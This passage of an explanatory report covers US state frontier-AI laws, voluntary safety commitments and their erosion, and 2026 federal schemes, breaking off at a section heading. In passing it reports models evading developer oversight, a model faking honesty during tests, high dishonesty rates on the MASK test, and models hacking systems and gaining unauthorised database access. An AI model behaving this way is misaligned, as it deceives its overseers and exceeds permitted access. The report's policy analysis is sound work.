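# Transparency, independent audits and legal liability for frontier AI developers: what they require in practice

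## What do transparency, auditability and liability mean for a frontier developer?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Transparency means that a developer discloses how it builds, tests and protects its models. Auditability means that an independent outsider can check those disclosures against the developer's private records. Liability means that the developer is legally responsible for harm its models cause. To these three, campaigners and some researchers add public participation, which means that ordinary people have a say in whether and how companies build such systems.

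Developers at first promised some of this voluntarily. California made part of it law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act also imposes disclosure duties. The state laws mainly require developers to publish information. Of the three, only Illinois's requires an audit, and neither California's nor Illinois's gives an injured person a new right to sue.

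### The parties and the terms

Suppose a hospital group buys access to a model and builds a tool for sorting emergency patients. The company that trained the model is the *developer*. The hospital group is a *deployer*, a business or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or service. The nurse who types in the symptoms is a *user*. If a patient having a heart attack is sent home because of the tool, a court may have to divide responsibility among the parties in this *liability chain*, including a developer that may never have heard of the hospital.

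An *outside evaluator* tests the model or examines the developer's practices. A *regulator* receives the filings that the law requires. California and Illinois gave that job to their emergency-management offices. New York gave it to its Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The *public* is everyone else the technology affects, including people who never use it.

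All three states define a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and Illinois include any later fine-tuning in that count. The heaviest duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The hospital chain trains no models, so it has no duties under these statutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, which covers any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A very capable model trained with fewer operations could meet that definition but not the legal one.

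In California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "deploy" means that the developer makes a model available to third parties. *Internal deployment* is the developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. SB 53 also covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight.

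What the state laws chiefly target is *catastrophic risk*. In California and Illinois this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
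- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The heart patient's case falls far outside this definition. Ordinary injury law would cover it, and the frontier statutes leave that law in place.

Most of the required disclosure goes into two documents. A *safety framework* is the developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks; the statutes call it a frontier AI framework. The developer publishes a *transparency report*, often called a "system card", with a new model to describe it and summarise its risk assessments. Those assessments draw on *evaluations*, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A *critical safety incident* is an event the developer must report to the authorities, such as a loss of control that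 injures someone. In an *independent audit*, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or legal compliance. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

In a *negligence* case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while *strict liability* requires no such proof. A *safe harbour* protects a party that meets stated conditions, such as a researcher who tests a model in good faith. A *private right of action* lets the injured person, not only the state, sue under a statute. *Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. The state laws still face this threat, since Congress tried unsuccessfully in 2025 to suspend most state AI legislation for ten years.

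### Four demands and the problems behind them

The case for openness begins with the fact that the developer holds the evidence about what data went into a model, which tests its staff ran and what they found. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they told the public. The average score was 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on measures to reduce risk, and 15 percent on the effects of models once in use. These scores predate SB 53, so they give a fair picture of what companies disclosed voluntarily when no frontier law applied.

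Even with more disclosure, outsiders could not confirm that what a developer discloses is true. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They also accept that much of the missing detail should stay secret because it would help thieves or competitors. These problems explain the demand for outside verification, in which an auditor reads the confidential material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on, much as financial auditors do.

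Bommasani and colleagues use history to support the same demand. In 1954 American cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger of smoking. Later, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. These cases show that firms with private evidence can mislead the public for decades, but not that AI companies are doing so, and Bommasani and colleagues expressly decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

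Without legal liability, a developer that skips a month of testing keeps the commercial gain, while strangers bear much of any resulting loss. A legal duty to compensate them moves that cost back to the company and gives it a reason to take care beforehand. Tobacco is again a useful example, because the payments were large but came late. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the manufacturers did not settle with state attorneys general until 1998, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

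The demand for public participation starts from a different complaint, that a few companies make decisions for people who have no vote on them. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, individuals cannot opt out of society-wide effects once AI systems are in wide use. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers range from the American Federation of Teachers to Steve Bannon, holds that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree." It also calls for independent oversight, honest statements of what systems can do, and legal liability for both developers and deployers.

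In the campaign's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 72 percent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. This is good evidence of broad sympathy but weak evidence of support for any particular rule, since a respondent can favour responsibility without having a view on negligence or strict liability. Lawmakers have acted least on this demand. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state and requires a state agency to consider outside views when it reviews the law's definitions, but it gives citizens no say in whether a company trains or releases a model.

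### How the demands depend on each other

A disclosure that nobody checks may be false, and an auditor needs a definite claim to check. "Our model is safe" is too vague to test, but an outsider can confirm or refute "our filter blocked 98 of 100 dangerous requests". A court needs records of what the company knew and when.

In an invented example, a large frontier developer called Ostrow publishes a transparency report with a new model. The report states that a filter stops the model from helping anyone make a dangerous pathogen, and that the filter blocked 98 of 100 test requests. The figure is accurate, but Ostrow's staff ran the test on the company's chat app. The filter is switched off for business customers who connect their own software to the model, and two employees know this.

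At first, publishing the report does little more than put the claim on record. Readers can't tell from the report which product the staff tested. A researcher with a business account might find the gap by chance, though Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of probing.

An auditor would have a much better chance, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company published. Asking where the 100 requests went would probably be enough. But the Illinois audit is annual, so a filter that stops running the week after the auditor leaves could stay off for most of a year. An auditor who checks only whether Ostrow followed its own framework would also accept a weak test if the framework allows one.

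California's attorney general could act before anyone is harmed. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Someone would first have to alert the attorney general, most plausibly one of the two employees. The law protects them from retaliation if their job is to manage such risks. SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and Ostrow could argue that its statement qualifies.

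A private lawsuit would come last, since it requires an injured person and proof that the model contributed to the injury. The person's lawyers could then demand internal messages, which would show what the two employees knew. If nobody misuses the model, there is no lawsuit and the claim stays uncorrected.

A panel of citizens would not catch the falsehood either, but it could usefully consider whether two failures in a hundred is tolerable for a danger of this kind. Checking Ostrow's records would not settle that question.

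The threat of penalties can make a developer's published claims vaguer, and vague claims are the hardest for auditors to test. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework and then penalises the developer for breaking it, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Bommasani and colleagues expect the opposite effect to prevail. They argue that once outsiders verify safety practices, careful companies will gain protection from lawsuits and careless ones will stand out, but this assumes that the verification takes place.

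### From pledges to statutes

The voluntary stage began in 2023, when the Biden administration and the G7 group of large economies drew up commitments for companies to publish reports on their models. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also provided for sharing more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch their models off. The attorney general could also have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive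 models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He still agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

That same month Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, and their working group published the California report in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would design their own safety practices, on the grounds that they understand their technology best, provided they disclose those practices. Outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system would allow others to test what the developers say.

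Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law keeps the earlier bill's provisions on disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but not its liability provision. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. Nor does it require an audit. A developer must describe how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but does not have to hire one.

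New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's text of the Act shares whole sentences with the California law, including one stating that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". That is the language of negligence law, but in both statutes it appears in the opening statements of purpose, where it carries no penalty.

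Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first state requirement for independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state adopted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. The audit duty does not begin until 1 January 2028.

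### The evidence dilemma

The arguments over each law involve a problem of timing that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. The term comes from an international scientific report on AI safety, which adds that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

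History has examples of harm from both delay and haste, though more from delay. The internet's designers built its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and in 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count connected machines, compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The weaknesses outlasted the incident because too much already depended on the original design. The case is also a warning about haste, because an early choice proved very hard to undo.

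SB 53 is meant to escape the dilemma by using regulation to produce evidence first. Companies disclose what they do and report what goes wrong, and legislators use this information to write better rules later. Singer and colleagues defend this as a critical first step that should be followed by others. Several of them worked on the California report, so they are hardly neutral, but they acknowledge that the risks have developed in the meantime. In 2025 the California report classed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as risks with unclear but growing evidence. By November 2026 Singer and colleagues were reporting that models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

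The approach therefore depends on the evidence arriving in time to be useful. California's first annual summary of reported incidents is due from January 2027, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

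## Have companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

Between 2023 and 2025, frontier developers in the United States were constrained mainly by their own voluntary promises. Researchers have since compared those promises with what the companies did. Judging by the evidence the companies published, they kept about half of their promises on average. They did well on promises that also suited them commercially, such as describing what a model can do. They showed little evidence of protecting their models from theft, and by mid-2026 four of the largest had weakened or dropped pledges to stop development if it became too dangerous.

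### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise them, the signatories undertook to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
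- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
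- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same ground. The White House set up no system for checking whether anyone kept them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to disclose what their models can do, which uses are inappropriate and how their risk assessments turned out. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that one signatory, Elon Musk's company xAI, had released its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety testing. xAI published a report on the model in August.

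The Seoul commitments centred on safety frameworks, which some companies already had. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. If Anthropic could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

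### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 76 percent of them. The whole team settled the rest.

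The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. The average score for the security of model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

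The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The Forum publishes guidance meant to help companies keep commitments like these, so membership may have helped. Companies that already took the commitments seriously may also have been more likely to join.

These scores measure published evidence, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent protection for its weights might say little about it, since the details could help a thief. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full credit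 for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. The scores also don't show whether a company would have done the same things without signing.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers safety conduct in general, including practices that no company promised. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The grades below include three of the index's six categories. "Existential safety" covers preparation for systems that humans might not be able to control.

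| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The questionnaire lets companies describe unpublished practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered it for the first time for the December 2025 edition. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the reviewers cannot inspect internal records. The letter grades also depend heavily on what the panel considers adequate. They do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI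 Safety Index* (2026) points out.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in both exercises even though the methods differ and the evidence is about 18 months apart, so the ranking is fairly credible. It is harder to say how good the leaders are in absolute terms, because OpenAI scored 83 percent in one exercise and a C in the other.

### xAI and the 50 percent threshold

A company's overall score may not show whether it kept a specific promise when it mattered. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI promised to deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 1 in 2. This was the framework's only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model.

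MASK tests a model on the same question twice, first neutrally and then under pressure to lie, and measures how often the model contradicts its own belief. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new coding model. The company wrote that this rate did not raise serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. The framework made no exception for coding models or weaker models, and the model card did not mention the threshold.

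In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), the watchdog AI Lab Watch compared the two documents and noticed the discrepancy. The Information reported the discrepancy the week Governor Newsom signed SB 53. AI Lab Watch noted that xAI had not replied when it republished its criticism.

xAI plainly broke its rule, but the breach says little about how dangerous the model was. AI Lab Watch had objected to the threshold before it got to the breach. A model that was secretly working against its developers could behave honestly during a test, and MASK mainly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. Even for a relevant test, AI Lab Watch considered a limit of 50 percent far too high. The case is therefore better evidence about xAI's promises than about its product.

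### Anthropic and the pledge to pause

Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company replaced it with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of some of those reports, and commitments that take competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

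Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could do harm. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its warning that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic had also hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it had not. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

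This reasoning is plausible, but most of it already applied in 2023. Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, and a pledge to pause only has an effect when others might carry on. The company's expectation that rivals or governments would follow had since changed. The pledge had always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. From October 2024, the policy also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 went further and removed the pledge itself.

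Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered the change a broken commitment. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments deserve trust. On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

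Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. That ranking is compatible with the statement, because the index compares companies with one another while the statement applies an absolute standard. The number and range of signers show that distrust of Anthropic is no longer limited to one group, but they do not establish how risky its systems are.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the institute's index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

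### Why the promises gave way

Critics' most basic objection is that the company making the promise can rewrite it. Anthropic's case supports them. The company issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and its own list shows that three of them followed within about three months of version 3.0. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing what changed. But a pledge to pause is different because it has no effect until pausing becomes expensive, which is when the company has the strongest motive to change the text.

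Vague wording explains some of the White House results but neither of the two cases. Wang and colleagues struggled to decide what counted as "advancing privacy" or "empowering trust and safety teams", and they gave companies credit for minimal effort. xAI broke its promise even though the threshold was exact enough for an outsider to detect the breach from two public documents.

Both companies also judged themselves. When its model failed the test, xAI decided that the result did not matter. Under its original policy, Anthropic would have decided whether its own protections were good enough to avoid a pause. Its new policy partly addresses this criticism, and the evaluator METR has since reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

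There was no set penalty for breaking a promise. xAI faced none under its framework, and its later fall from fourth to seventh place in the index reflects far more than one test result. Anthropic's reputation did suffer, which points to a perverse effect. Anthropic had promised the most and explained its retreat in public, and it attracted a petition, while companies that never promised to pause had nothing to retract.

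Anthropic itself gave the last weakness, that competitors need not follow, as a reason. That reason applies better to the pause than to most other promises. Stopping work for six months gives rivals a lead, but publishing a test result or rewarding someone who finds a flaw puts a company at little disadvantage by comparison. xAI did not mention competition when it explained its coding model's score, and a rival's behaviour would not have prevented it from acknowledging its own threshold.

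### What voluntary rules are good for

Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that developers see their models first and know which tests are informative, and that voluntary rules let companies try different methods before a government picks one. The xAI case shows the value of this flexibility. If a legislature had written the 50 percent MASK threshold into law in 2025, every developer might now be working to satisfy a test that critics consider nearly irrelevant.

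Rules also become outdated. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Two months later, when more companies signed, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Amending a statute would normally take much longer. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technological advances had helped make an earlier House report on AI policy obsolete.

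The best evidence in defence of voluntary promises is that the companies' safety frameworks informed later laws. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Legislators could require companies to publish a framework because several companies had already shown that it was possible. At the end of 2025, xAI replaced its August document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it describes as complying with the California law. Under that law, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine.

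This history suggests that voluntary promises work better as a step towards legislation than as a substitute for it, since the promises that lasted best were ones that lawmakers wrote into law.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Competition law makes it hard for the leading companies to pause together, which would be the obvious remedy if pausing alone only helps less careful rivals. The law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers lose when companies stop competing. A safety motive does not automatically exempt such an agreement.

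On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Their case is difficult because several executives can hold and express the same opinion without having agreed on anything. Whatever the court decides, the suit could make executives more cautious about discussing a slowdown.

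The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share methods for testing models, since each would remain free to compete. A joint pause would remain legally risky because a shared limit on training would restrict competition directly.

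### The federal schemes of 2026

The federal government could in principle solve this problem by imposing the same limits on everyone, but in 2026 the Trump administration chose two voluntary schemes.

President Trump signed the first, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It concerns models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The public release may come well after that.

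A developer that refuses faces no legal consequences, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. But refusal might bring national security scrutiny and damage the developer's reputation, according to Mondaq's legal analysis, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement the functional equivalent of a licensing regime, in which the president controls when companies may release their models.

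Outsiders have had little way to settle that dispute, because the administration kept the details secret. The White House reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests classified, but it is harder to see why the public should not know what participating companies agree to.

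The second scheme, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company is to put in place "robust internal controls", which should monitor a model's capabilities and prevent it from hacking. Each is also to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to consider the auditor's reports.

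Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), Duball found no announced means of enforcement. A company that declines to sign, or signs and does nothing, faces no stated penalty. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps.

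Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start. He had circulated its first draft, according to people familiar with the drafting cited by Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026).

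The accord's main advance over the 2023 commitments is the external auditor. An auditor can examine records that Wang and colleagues never saw, and could have asked xAI why it ignored its threshold. But the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and press accounts mention no promise to publish them. The accord's wording is also loose, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. For the earlier pledges, Wang and colleagues suggested a public report six months after signing on what each company had done to keep each commitment. On that schedule, reports on the September accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

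## What must developers publish by law?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to release a transparency report with every new model. New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begin in two stages, in 2027 and 2028. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to document general-purpose models since August 2025, but they give most of these documents to regulators and business customers, not to the public. The American laws list the subjects a company must write about but let it decide how much risk is acceptable.

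### Thresholds and dates

New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, so the three laws share the same thresholds and differ mainly in their dates and in what the two later states added.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
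| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027, "in detail" | From 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers) | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; risk summaries must be machine-readable |
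| Confidential summaries on internal use (large developers) | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Same as New York |
| Ownership statement (large developers) | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois provision on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from 1 January 2027, the general effective date given in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

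New York's casualty threshold is "more than fifty people", according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also known as S.8828. Some lawyers' summaries give the figure as 100, which probably comes from the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described that bill as covering 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. S.8828, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), repealed and replaced that version.

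### The safety framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects, and the other two states repeat them. The company has to describe:

- how it uses national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice;
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
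- the protections it applies when a model reaches a threshold;
- how it reviews those protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the protections;
- what prompts it to update the framework, and how large a change to a model calls for a new transparency report;
- how it secures unreleased model weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
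- which internal governance practices make sure that staff carry all this out;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

A company's framework might commit it to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until a tested filter is in place. The law would then require the company to keep that commitment. The company could also cover biological risks by promising only to consider them case by case, but an attorney general would then find it much harder to prove a breach.

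New York may expect more than California. Its statute requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. No regulator or court has yet applied the New York wording. New York's new office for frontier AI can also write rules that require further reports or publications. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be as it puts its law into practice.

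The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Taken literally, this allows a company to loosen a safeguard and release a model before publishing the new text.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer's report for a new model must include basic information that could fit on an ordinary product page: the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

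Large developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A company that used no outside evaluators could satisfy the requirement about them by saying so. The statutes do not require developers to publish the test questions, the number of attempts or the raw results. Illinois wants the summaries in machine-readable form so that outsiders can check companies' claims more easily, but the format adds no evidence for those claims.

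A company must publish the report before or when it releases the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August, which broke at most a voluntary promise. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would break California law. The duty also applies when a company substantially modifies an existing model, though the company defines "substantial" in its own framework.

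Developers do not have to state in the report how much computing power they used for training. That figure determines whether the law covers a model, so a reader who finds no report for a new model often can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. California's legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the definitions will expand over time.

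### Internal models and confidential filings

A company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a transparency report, because that duty begins only when it makes the model available to others. It may do this to test the model for longer or to keep it for its own programmers.

For these models, the public depends on the state. A large developer must send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This provision does not itself require an assessment. But the developer must describe in its framework how it assesses these risks, and must then follow the framework, which puts pressure on it to make an assessment.

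California lets the company choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to the change. All three states exempt the summaries from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. The annual public reports in New York and Illinois may include any information the responsible agency considers relevant to frontier safety, so they could include some general findings about internal use. California's annual report on incidents has no such provision.

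Officials in one state may also have information that officials in another lack. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to start because its Department of Financial Services runs the programme and the statute lets the office share summaries with other government bodies. The exchange would help officials compare companies, but the public would learn nothing from it directly.

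New York and Illinois also require developers to state who owns them. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more, so going public can sharply reduce the number of owners a developer has to name. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which will show which companies consider themselves covered. California's law does not provide for such a list.

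### What companies may black out

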